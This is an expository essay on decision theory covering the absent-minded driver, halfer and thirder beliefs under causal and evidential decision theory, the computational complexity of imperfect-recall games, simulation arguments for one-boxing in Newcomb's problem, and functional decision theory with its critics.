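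A driver who combines thirding with CDT keeps his plan but values it differently once he reaches an exit. The computer scientists Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that in the bar he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at an exit he would refuse it, even though he had known he would reach one.

The remaining combination is the strangest. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz found that a halfer who follows CDT always prefers some other option to the coin he has chosen. With the original payoffs, suppose he has settled on the coin that continues two times in three. As a halfer, he gives 1/3 each to three possibilities:

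- he is at the first exit and will leave there;
- he is at the first exit and will go on to the second;
- he is at the second exit.

So if he is at the first exit, he gives the coin only a 1/2 chance of making him continue, although its known bias is 2/3. This makes tossing the coin, which is worth 4/3, look worse than simply continuing, which is worth 5/3. But once he decides to continue without a coin, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, and leaving looks better still.

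One way to try to choose between halfing and thirding is to see which loses money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet on which halfers lose. A fair coin decides whether a halfer faces a choice once (heads) or twice (tails). Each time, a bookie offers her a bet that wins her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. She gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the bet looks worth taking. But after tails she takes it twice and loses $2, so her expected result is 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.45.

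She loses because she considers each bet separately, as CDT would have her do. A halfer who followed EDT would take accepting now as evidence that she accepts on both occasions after tails, so she would count the loss as $2 and refuse. The bet is therefore an argument against combining halfing with CDT, not against halfing alone. Halfing and thirding each preserve the plan when combined with one of the two decision theories, which may also explain why people draw opposite conclusions from the driver. Schwarz's draft used the case to argue for halfing, whereas *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver* (Baratgin and Walliser, 2010) took it to support thirding.

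### Whether the driver is really two players

The economist Itzhak Gilboa took the division furthest by replacing the driver with two agents. The two are equally likely to face the first exit, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If they must behave alike, the only solution is for each to continue with probability 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein object that this game has a second solution, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who exits comes first and the payoff is 0. Otherwise the first agent continues, the second exits, and the payoff is 4. The average is 2, which no plan of the original driver can achieve. Aumann and colleagues can rule this out because they require the same reasoning to apply at both exits, and the driver cannot know which of the two agents he is supposed to be.

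The other objection is harder to answer. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would think of the drive as a game between two selves. They add that Gilboa's description assumes from the start that the driver cannot control what he does at a later exit, so it is no surprise that the puzzle disappears. Aumann and colleagues said that such control would take wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply why a rational driver should believe that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later. A causal decision theorist can grant that it is strong evidence and still deny that it gives him control. So the two sides disagree about EDT and CDT rather than about the driver's memory.

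Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, side with Aumann and colleagues, but more cautiously. They find it difficult to make sense of a player controlling future actions in many of these games, and consider the approach less suitable where a person has such control. It best fits John Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the "player" is an organisation of several agents who each make choices and share its goals but cannot communicate.

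Even selves who share a goal can settle on a bad result. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe a player who goes left or right, forgets which, and then goes left or right again. The player scores 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times, and 0 otherwise. If each self expects the other to go left, each does best by going left, and the player scores 1. Someone choosing the whole plan would go right twice. EDT doesn't rule out the worse result, because the player can tell the first choice from the second, so under EDT, going right at one is not evidence of going right at the other.

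Other economists gave the driver slightly more freedom. Halpern let him revise the plan only at the first exit, and Pierpaolo Battigalli let him change his present act together with his acts in situations that would never arise under the plan. Both approaches still give the answer 2/3. In Halpern's version, the driver might infer from his wish to change the plan that he is at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he shouldn't also infer something when he has no such wish.

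Whether planning and acting agree also depends on how the driver's memory fails. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* covers cases where the driver's information doesn't sort the exits into groups that look alike. For example, a driver might recognise the first exit when he is there, but be unsure at the second which one he has reached. Board shows that with information of this general kind, the best plan can fail the one-exit test.

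### What each division costs to compute

Forgetting can be useful to a computer program. The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em worked with simplified versions of the game in which the player forgets unimportant details. Tewolde and colleagues, including Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, compare how much computation it takes to solve games of this kind under three different goals.

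The first is the best plan. The second is an EDT equilibrium, in which the player cannot gain by making the same change in every situation that looks like the present one. The third is a CDT equilibrium, in which he cannot gain by changing what he does on only one occasion. The EDT change is judged by its value before the game starts, which for the driver agrees with halfing. For the CDT change, each occasion is weighted by the probability of reaching it, which agrees with thirding. The driver's answer is 2/3 under all three.

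The answers differ if there are three exits and only the third is worth anything, say 6. Continuing with probability p is worth 6p²(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of about 0.89 at p = 2/3. Always exiting is worth 0, yet it is a CDT equilibrium, because a driver who is going to leave at the second exit gains nothing by passing the first. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because he would gain by changing what he does at all the exits together. More generally, every best plan is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, but not the other way round.

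For a single player, the costs are as follows. High precision allows an exponentially small error, and moderate precision only a polynomially small one.

| Goal | High precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some plan reaches a given value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium, with a fixed limit on the options in each situation | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
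| Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

A method runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. No known method solves an NP-complete problem that fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. PLS contains problems that can be solved by making small improvements until no more are possible, though this may take very many steps. CLS is a part of PLS that researchers believe to be easier. The EDT results are new in the 2024 paper and settle a question that earlier work by Tewolde and others left open. Without the limit on options, no polynomial-time method can find EDT equilibria even at moderate precision, unless a widely held conjecture is false.

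With more than one player, an equilibrium may not exist. Lambert and colleagues imagine a policeman chasing the driver, who can wait either at the first exit or on the highway, while a camera ensures that the driver cannot escape by the second exit. The driver escapes by continuing past both exits if the policeman is at the first exit, or by taking the first exit if the policeman is on the highway. Tossing a coin at each exit is a poor way to be unpredictable, because the driver may pass the first exit and then take the second. The driver's best reply is therefore either always to continue or always to exit. The policeman can counter either plan, so no pair of plans are best replies to each other.

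Lambert and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if each occasion has its own chooser. In equilibrium in this game, the driver continues with probability about 0.62 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability about 0.45. Finding such a CDT equilibrium is in general about as hard as finding an equilibrium in an ordinary game without forgetting. Tewolde and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, merely deciding whether an EDT equilibrium exists is harder.

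They ask whether CDT might therefore suit agents with limited computing power. It may, but CDT equilibria are easier to find partly because they meet a weaker condition. In the equilibrium of the policeman game, the driver escapes about 38% of the time, but a driver who planned always to take the first exit would escape the same policeman about 55% of the time.

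## The prediction as another place where the agent might be

The absentminded driver does not know which of two exits he has reached. According to one argument, the chooser in Newcomb's problem doesn't know where she is either. A very accurate predictor might work by simulating her, and the simulated chooser would also see two boxes. So when she sees the boxes, she can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, her choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. That possibility gives a follower of CDT a causal reason to take one box.

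### One-boxing for causal reasons

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, put this argument forward in 2005 as a way to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out the numbers. Suppose the predictor is always right, and the chooser gives a probability of 0.5 to being the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box makes the real chooser $1,000,000 richer than taking both would. If she is the real chooser, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by:

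0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This is still CDT's usual formula, with where she is as one of the facts K that her act can't influence.

Even a small probability of being the simulation is enough. If she gives it probability q, the expected advantage of taking one box is q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000, which is positive whenever q is above 1/1001. A causal decision theorist who finds the idea far-fetched but gives it a probability of 1% should still take one box.

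The argument can also apply to transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor simulates the chooser looking at a full right-hand box, and fills the real one only if the simulation leaves the $1,000 behind. If she is disposed to take both boxes, the real box will be empty, so if she sees a million she must be the simulation, and she should take one box. If she is disposed to take one box, she may be either the simulation or the real chooser, and taking one box is still better by nearly $500,000. The later self who took both boxes in the earlier discussion assumed that she was the real chooser.

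### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

A less reliable predictor can simulate the chooser only some of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine one that tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The real chooser finds the million with probability 75% if she one-boxes and 25% if she two-boxes. Before the game, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

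Someone facing the boxes is now in Sleeping Beauty's position, with one chooser after heads and two after tails. The simulation corresponds to one of Beauty's two awakenings after tails, so a halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation and a thirder assigns 1/3. The table shows what follows under CDT for the usual million and for a smaller prize of $2,500.

| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
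| Probability of being the simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Margin for one-boxing, prize of $1,000,000 | $249,250 | about $332,667 |
| Margin for one-boxing, prize of $2,500 | −$125 | about $167 |

Whether she is a halfer or a thirder doesn't affect what she does when a million dollars is at stake, but it does when the amount is $2,500. One-boxing is still better ex ante, by $250, but a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes.

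Thirding gets this right because the game contains 1.5 choosers on average, and thirding's margin multiplied by 1.5 equals the ex ante margin. That ex ante margin is $499,000 for the large prize and $250 for the small one. So thirding and the ex ante calculation always favour the same act here.

### Dependants and their dependence functions

Most Newcomb-like problems don't involve a coin and a simulation, so Cooper and colleagues ask how far the method extends. They call any part of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a dependant. A dependence function gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the 75% predictor fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. They also treat the agent as a dependant, one that does exactly what her policy specifies. At each step of the problem, one dependant acts and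 so determines the next step, until somebody gets a payoff.

The best policy ex ante is the one with the highest expected payoff given that the agent follows it. This standard is evidential, so it favours one-boxing even when the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT, with suitable self-locating beliefs, permits this policy. CDT permits a policy if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to act differently on any one occasion.

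Piccione and Rubinstein's result about planners who forget already covers problems in which every dependant is an exact copy of the agent. It relies on thirding, which in its general form, called generalised thirding, works for any number of copies:

P(s) = expected number of times the agent is in situation s ÷ expected number of times the agent is in any situation

One can try to apply this result to other dependants by replacing each of them with a group of exact copies whose choices together produce the same behaviour.

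### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues try this on a twin prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and the police wake her twice to make the choice. If she defects on either occasion, it counts as defecting. Dorothea cares only about her own sentence, and her payoffs are:

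| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her.

Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability:

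F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 when Dorothea is certain to defect and 5/6 when Dorothea is certain to cooperate. She would behave the same way if, each time she woke, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did and otherwise did the opposite.

In this model, Theodora runs six simulations over her two awakenings, and there is one real Dorothea. By generalised thirding, Dorothea assigns a probability of 1/7 to being the real one and 6/7 to being a simulation.

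She can now compare the two acts by their causal effects. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her act matters only when the other two simulations running at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her cooperation then raises the probability that Theodora cooperates on this occasion from 1/6 to 5/6. That helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p), and the benefit is 3. Multiplying these together gives 3 × 2/3 × 2p(1 − p) × F(p), or 4p(1 − p)F(p). So the advantage of cooperating over defecting is:

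6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

If Dorothea is certain to cooperate, the other simulations never disagree, so her act as a simulation changes nothing and she would rather defect. If she is certain to defect, the same reasoning gives her no reason to change. In between, the two acts are tied at two values of p. CDT therefore permits three policies:

| Probability of cooperating | Value ex ante |
|---|---|
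| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68, the lowest possible |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19, the highest possible |

Without the simulations, Dorothea would have defected under CDT, so the method makes the best policy available to a causal decision theorist, but also the worst. The worst policy, cooperating 36% of the time, is unstable. If she initially expected to cooperate slightly more often than that, cooperating would look better, and her probability of cooperating would rise towards 88%. If she initially expected to cooperate slightly less often, she would end up certain to defect, and CDT would then give her no reason to change.

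### When the method works

The example works because F can be written as a sum of terms with no negative coefficients, one for each combination of acts that the simulations might produce. The dependence function is always a polynomial of this kind when the dependant responds to a fixed number of independently sampled acts, and the converse holds too. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT then permits exactly those policies from which no small shift towards any act would raise the ex ante value. The best policy always meets this condition, but worse ones, such as defecting with certainty, can also meet it.

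Not every polynomial fits a simulation model. For example, a dependant who cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p) always cooperates if the agent tosses a fair coin, and never cooperates if the agent is certain to defect. In a simulation model, this dependant would have to defect whenever all the simulations defected. But that sometimes happens when the agent tosses a fair coin, so the dependant could not always cooperate with a coin-tosser.

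If the dependence functions are merely continuous (without sudden jumps), simulations can still approximate them. The dependant samples N acts and applies the dependence function to the proportion in which the agent cooperated. As N grows, the best policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original, and CDT permits a best policy in each approximate problem. But perversely chosen approximations, with small wiggles added, can make CDT permit policies close to almost anything, which weakens the result.

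If the functions are differentiable, meaning they have a definite rate of change at each policy, simulations are unnecessary. Cooper and colleagues give each dependant a weight that reflects how strongly its behaviour responds to the agent's policy, and multiply the expected numbers in generalised thirding by these weights. They call this generalised generalised thirding, and prove that with it CDT again permits exactly the policies that no small shift would improve.

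Their second version of the twins' problem needs this extension. Dorothea's own medication now makes her choose at random 20% of the time, so if she means to cooperate with probability p, she actually does so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks Theodora is equally likely to cooperate on both occasions taken together, which makes the probability on each one √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of simulations produces a square root. The ex ante value is 2.1 + 0.8p, so Dorothea should always cooperate. Three ways of assigning her self-locating beliefs lead CDT to permit this:

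| Method | Probability of being the medicated Dorothea | Advantage of cooperating when she expects to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| N simulations at each of Theodora's awakenings | 1/(2N + 1) | about 0.8/(2N + 1), for large N |
| Simulations that match only the rate of change at p = 1 | 1/3 | 4/15 |
| Weights of 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In each row, the advantage is 0.8, the rate at which the ex ante value rises with p, divided by the total weight of all the places where she might be. The method works because this makes CDT's comparison a scaled copy of the ex ante comparison for small changes of policy.

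It also makes the probabilities hard to take literally. Dorothea can assign a probability of 1/3, 1/6 or almost zero to being herself without changing the resulting policies. The same is true in the first version. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation at each awakening and ignored its result, Dorothea's probability of being herself would fall from 1/7 to 1/9, and CDT would permit the same three policies. Cooper and colleagues say they want beliefs that justify good policies, but a belief about where one is should depend on evidence, and the evidence here doesn't determine the probability. The probabilities look more like weights chosen to make the sum give the right result.

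### Poisoned wine and matching coins

The method fails when a dependence function jumps. Suppose somebody gives the agent a bottle of wine, which a demon poisoned the day before if it predicted any chance that she would drink. Good wine is worth 1 to her, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent who expects never to drink knows the wine is safe. If she is the one holding the bottle, drinking is better by 1. If she is the demon's prediction, her act makes no difference, since nobody is going to drink. So she has a reason to drink as long as she gives any probability to being the one with the bottle.

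Changing the agent's self-locating beliefs does not help. Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy fails here on any theory that meets two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some probability to being an exact copy of herself that may exist, where her choice makes a difference to what that copy does. Second, she must give no probability to situations that cannot arise.

The method also requires the agent and the simulation to randomise independently. In another game, the agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box the simulation leaves, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which earns $0.50 on average, and this is the only policy that CDT with thirding permits. If their coins always match, she can never win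 the $3, so she should take neither box. But if she expects the simulation to take neither, then as the real chooser she will think each box has an even chance of containing the $3, and CDT tells her to buy one.

### Whether a prediction contains the person

All of this assumes that the chooser might be inside the prediction. Aaronson supports this assumption by defining "you" as "anything that suffices to predict your future behavior". He adds that predicting this one choice is as hard as predicting everything else about a person, because she could base the choice on anything. In his example, the chooser remembers a camp counsellor who told her off for hiding candy bars, counts the letters in a phrase about it, and takes one box because the number is odd. He thinks a predictor that can predict such a choice has to run a copy of her.

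Readers of Aaronson's blog objected that the predictor only has to forecast how many boxes the agent opens, which may depend on a small part of her brain. One pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether she had heard of it and accepted it. Aaronson replied that the predictor needs to reproduce only whatever her choice might be sensitive to, at the moment she chooses. This weakens his position considerably, since most people don't choose by counting letters, and a predictor who is right 75% of the time could probably use a questionnaire.

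Cooper and colleagues suggest that the chooser should perhaps identify with the prediction even if it runs no copy of her, because it will match her act exactly and what matters is how a thing behaves or functions. But an imperfect prediction does not match exactly, and the suggestion may also count too many things as the chooser. Suppose that smokers have a harmful gene with probability 75% and abstainers with probability 25%. If the smoker takes her policy as evidence about the gene to the same degree, the gene has the same dependence function as the 75% predictor. The same calculation would then give her a probability of 1/3 of being her own gene, and CDT would recommend that she give up smoking. Hardly any causal decision theorist would accept that. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave open what produces the dependence, so their mathematics does not distinguish a forecast from a gene.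 One could answer that a gene doesn't reason about smoking, but a questionnaire used to make a prediction doesn't reason about boxes either.

### Whose money the simulation wants

A chooser inside a simulation has a reason to take one box only if she wants the real chooser to be rich. When Aaronson repeated his argument in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated chooser would find in the box, and another asked why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation once it had its answer. If it does, a selfish chooser gains nothing from either act when she is simulated, so only the case where she is real matters to her. If she is equally likely to be real or simulated, two-boxing is better by $500 on average.

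Aaronson replied to an earlier reader that her goal is, by assumption, to maximise what the real chooser earns. The forum essay *Simulation aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption and says that the theory may fail at this point, but that a designer would want to build an agent that behaves this way. With Newcomb's payoffs, she needs to care only slightly about the real chooser's earnings. If she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, she should take one box if, as the simulation, she values a dollar for the real chooser at more than a tenth of a cent. The difficulty disappears if the money is going to a real charity that she cares about whether or not she is simulated.

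The problem is worse for Dorothea. In the last row of the table for the medicated version, she gives a probability of 5/6 to being Theodora herself, not a simulation of Dorothea that Theodora runs, yet she counts only Dorothea's payoffs. Each twin in the story is self-interested, so if Dorothea seriously thought she was probably Theodora, she would presumably worry about Theodora's sentence.

### Being in one of two places and choosing for both

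Other defenders of one-boxing also place the chooser before the prediction, but they don't assume she is unsure where she is. For Spohn, her decision causes both the act and the prediction. On other views, she chooses the output of a computation that the predictor also works out. *Notes on can you control the past* claims that her way of deciding may also operate inside the predictor, but denies that the whole person, with her experiences, exists there.

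Cooper and colleagues point out that the mechanism is different. In the simulation argument, the chooser can influence either the prediction or which boxes the real person takes, but never both. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing therefore beats two-boxing by only $499,500. If one choice settles both, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, a difference of $999,000.

The two approaches can also recommend different acts. Suppose the prisoners in the twin prisoner's dilemma wear different coloured shoes, and both know who is wearing which. Under the usual rule for self-locating beliefs, a person gives zero probability to being someone who sees something she doesn't see. Each twin therefore knows which one she is, and CDT recommends defecting. If a single choice determines what both twins do, the shoes don't matter and they should cooperate. Cooper and colleagues avoid defection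 by dropping the usual rule, so that a twin who sees she is wearing red shoes can still think she may be the one in blue.

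## The agent as a computation

In the simulation argument, the chooser is in one of two places and doesn't know which, while under functional decision theory (FDT) she is in both. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. Anything that computes the same function on the same inputs gets the same output, so when the chooser settles the output, she settles it everywhere the function is computed on those inputs.

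Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a forerunner, timeless decision theory (TDT), in 2010. He imagined making two offers to a follower of CDT. The first would bind her to take one box in Newcomb's problem, before the predictor makes the forecast. The second would bind her not to smoke, before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first offer and refuse the second. Yet philosophers had argued that a consistent person must treat the two problems alike, and either one-box and abstain or two-box and smoke. Yudkowsky concluded that the problems must differ in some way that matters to the choice. He and Soares say the difference is that the predictor reasons about what the agent will decide, while a gene does not.

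### Choosing an output

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world both work out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other will too, although no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays subjunctively depend on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are not linked in this way. Had one owner bought a green calculator instead, the other calculator would still be pink.

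The rules for CDT and FDT look much alike:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what she has observed, and E(V) is expected utility. As before, do(...) supposes something while ignoring its usual causes. In CDT, the agent supposes a change in her physical act and follows the causal arrows from there. In FDT, she supposes a change in the output of her decision function, and the graph has arrows from that output to everything that depends on it, including other people's forecasts.

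CDT and FDT also treat observations differently. A follower of CDT revises her probabilities to fit what she sees. A follower of FDT keeps her original probabilities and uses the observation only to identify which output she is choosing, such as the output for a full box or for an empty one. FDT appears on both sides of its own rule, which is harmless because the agent needs only a name for the output, not its value.

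In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners carry out the same function. Each gets $1,000,000 if its output is to leave the thousand, and $1,000 if its output is to take it, so the function should return "leave it". Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that because you control your own algorithm, you also control your twin's, which is the same one.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's function. Changing the output from "both boxes" to "one box" raises the probability that the opaque box is full from 1% to 99%. The output "both boxes" is therefore worth $11,000 and "one box" $990,000, the same values that EDT gives the two acts. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for one-boxing under EDT, which must be a slip.) An agent who has reasoned this far is 99% sure that the box is full, but that doesn't give her a reason to take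 both. To consider taking both, she has to suppose that her function had a different output, in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

FDT recommends smoking, while EDT does not. The gene does not compute the smoker's decision, so the graph has no arrow from her output to the gene. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion replaces the gene. It makes people like smoking, which is then worth $1,000 to them, but the agent cannot tell whether she likes it. People who like smoking carry out a different function from people who dislike it or are indifferent, so choosing the output of the first function affects her act only if she has the lesion. If she has the lesion with probability p, her expected gain from choosing to smoke is p × $1,000, and her risk of cancer stays the same.

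Yudkowsky and Soares want philosophers to drop the smoking lesion problem because it requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires and because it is unfair to evidential decision theory (EDT). If she lived among followers of EDT, none of them would smoke, so she would see no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

### Garrabrant's grid

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Cartesian Frames*, sorts decision theories by three choices. A theory can judge acts by their effects or by what they are evidence of. It can have the agent update on what she observes or keep the standpoint she had before observing it. And it can treat the agent as a physical thing or as a computation. These choices give eight theories. The last two columns below show what each recommends to perfect twins, and to the player in the coin-toss game who faces a perfect predictor and has just seen tails.

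| The agent is | It judges acts by | It updates | Name | Twins | Pay after tails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body | Evidence | Yes | EDT | Cooperate | No |
| A body | Evidence | No | Updateless EDT | Cooperate | Yes |
| A body | Effects | Yes | CDT | Defect | No |
| A body | Effects | No | Updateless CDT | Defect | Only if the policy can affect the forecast |
| A computation | Evidence | Yes | Evidential TDT | Cooperate | No |
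| A computation | Evidence | No | Evidential FDT | Cooperate | Yes |
| A computation | Effects | Yes | TDT | Cooperate | No |
| A computation | Effects | No | FDT | Cooperate | Yes |

The twins defect under only two of the eight theories. A follower of CDT can reach cooperation either by judging acts as evidence or by regarding herself as a computation, so the twins' success under FDT doesn't show which change she needs.

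The grid also helps sort out complaints about FDT. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a person who must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right box. FDT recommends the left box even though she can see the bomb, because if her function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have left no bomb there. MacAskill considers this absurd. But an agent who is a computation and updates on what she sees will pay the $100, so FDT's recommendation also requires that she not update on seeing the bomb.

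### Whether the theories face the same problem

Sylvester Kollin argues that the third choice, whether the agent is a body or a computation, differs in kind from the other two. It concerns what an agent is, while whether to update and whether to judge acts by their effects concern how an agent should decide. He thinks we should settle what an agent is before comparing decision theories, because every decision problem contains an agent. If two theories define the agent differently, they apply to different problems, so we can't compare their recommendations or the winnings of agents who follow them.

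In the twin prisoner's dilemma, there are four possible outcomes if the chooser is one body, but only two if the chooser is the function, as there were for the pair that had to act alike. FDT recommends cooperation because it leaves out the two outcomes in which the prisoners choose differently. Kollin points out that updating never comes up here, since neither prisoner observes anything.

Kollin makes the point with an invented rival, genetic decision theory. On this theory, an agent is some genetic material, so identical twins are a single agent. When one twin cooperates, the other does too, "because" they are the same agent, and both get the million. One could then claim that genetic decision theory outperforms CDT. Kollin finds this uninteresting for two reasons. First, nobody has argued that it is useful or natural to think of agents as genes, and the twins cooperate only because we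 think of them that way. Second, the problem has changed, because the person in the other cell is now you. He compares FDT and updateless CDT to two hedonists who agree that pleasure is all that matters but disagree about which beings are conscious. The hedonists will recommend different acts, but their disagreement isn't about ethics.

Kollin makes a similar complaint about the comparison with EDT. Someone who follows EDT but regards herself as a computation can reason that, if she smokes because she is following her decision theory, she is no longer like the people whose smoking revealed the gene. She can then smoke, as FDT recommends, and FDT loses its advantage over EDT in that case. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment* quotes a related view, that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT".

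Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that functional decision theory (FDT) can evaluate an act by considering situations in which the agent never gets to perform it. Suppose the boxes are transparent, the right-hand one is full, and the agent considers the output "take both". If her function had that output, the predictor would probably have left that box empty, so she would not be looking at a full box. Schwarz concludes that FDT assesses the hypothesis that FDT recommends the act, rather than the act itself.

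Kollin's conclusion is a little too strong, though. The prisoners' cells, money and bodies are the same on either description, so we can still ask what each theory advises the person in the left-hand cell to do. His argument is more persuasive as a warning about what we can conclude from the answer. If FDT's advice turns out better for her only because the theory treats her as being in both cells, we still need an argument that she is in both.

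### Testing a division by prediction

Several readers replied that genetic decision theory is false because identical twins often decide differently. If one twin follows genetic decision theory and the other follows CDT, the first will cooperate and get nothing, and the second will take the thousand. Someone who grew up watching a twin make different choices has good evidence that the two of them are not one agent. One reader concluded that the extent to which two things are the same agent is an empirical question. He thought that followers of CDT make a corresponding mistake in Newcomb's problem, because they are sure that they have no copies.

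Kollin agrees that the genetic division is bad, as a twin who chooses differently shows. But he denies that we should prefer a division because agents who adopt it end up richer. He thinks the example shows that this idea is absurd, since anyone can invent a division that does well by its own standards. He also doubts that a follower of CDT has to be wrong about copies. She may know that the predictor has a perfect copy of her and not care, because nothing she does will affect it.

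Twins who choose differently are not one agent, but twins who always choose alike may be either one agent in two cells or two agents who are very good evidence about each other. The test cannot distinguish these two cases because the twins would behave the same way in both. EDT recommends cooperation in either case, while CDT recommends it only in the first. The test can therefore rule out the genetic division, but it gives a follower of CDT no reason to adopt the computational one.

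Kollin considers another reply, that we may just find it obvious that perfect twins should cooperate, without being able to say whether the reason lies in how to decide or in what agents are. On this view, we could learn something about a theory's idea of an agent from its advice to the twins. Kollin has some sympathy with this, but thinks we can usually tell the two kinds of reason apart. He finds it plausible that an agent determines what her exact duplicates do. But when two people are merely similar, he thinks FDT's idea of an agent doesn't lead them to cooperate, and that each would need to treat their own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

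### When two computations are the same

To apply FDT, you have to know what else computes the agent's function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is a fact about this. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign where the ordinary one shows none, and no sign where the ordinary one shows a minus. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different function. If people there put the sign in front of positive numbers, it computes the same function in another notation. The machine's internal workings are consistent with both readings. So even when a predictor simulates you, whether the simulation runs your function depends on how someone reads its output. According to MacAskill, under FDT you should then take one box on one reading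 and both on another.

He adds that most attempts to define computation in physical terms allow a single process to carry out many functions at once. Some part of the American economy might happen to have the same structure as your decision function. If you then suppose that the function had a different output, you must also suppose that the economy was different, and that difference could easily outweigh the money in the boxes.

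One reader replied that it doesn't matter which interpretation of the foreign calculator is right. If 2 + 2 were 5, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5. This seems correct, and it greatly weakens the example, because FDT requires the forecast to vary with the agent's output, and a forecast can do that in any notation. But the reply doesn't explain why the economy shouldn't also vary with the output.

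Another reader showed how an agent might prove that a twin will match her without first defining sameness. Suppose one twin sits in a red room and the other in a blue room, and their programs are written in two languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. The twin in the red room assumes that her procedure cooperates in her situation. If she swaps the words "red" and "blue" throughout the complete record of that computation, the result is still a valid record, so the procedure also cooperates in the blue room. Translating the program never changes what it does, so her twin cooperates. If she assumes that she defects, the same steps show that her twin defects. She therefore cooperates. The argument would also work for the twins in red and blue shoes, provided the colour doesn't otherwise affect their reasoning.

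### Supposing an impossible output

If a function returns "one box" for certain inputs, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily makes 7336. An agent who asks what would happen if it returned "both boxes" is supposing something impossible, which philosophers call a counterpossible. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek notes that even FDT's defenders admit they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be impossible, and that people are fairly good at imagining how a forecast of their behavior would change if they were going to act differently. But their rule needs a graph of what depends on the function's output, and they say that inferring this graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

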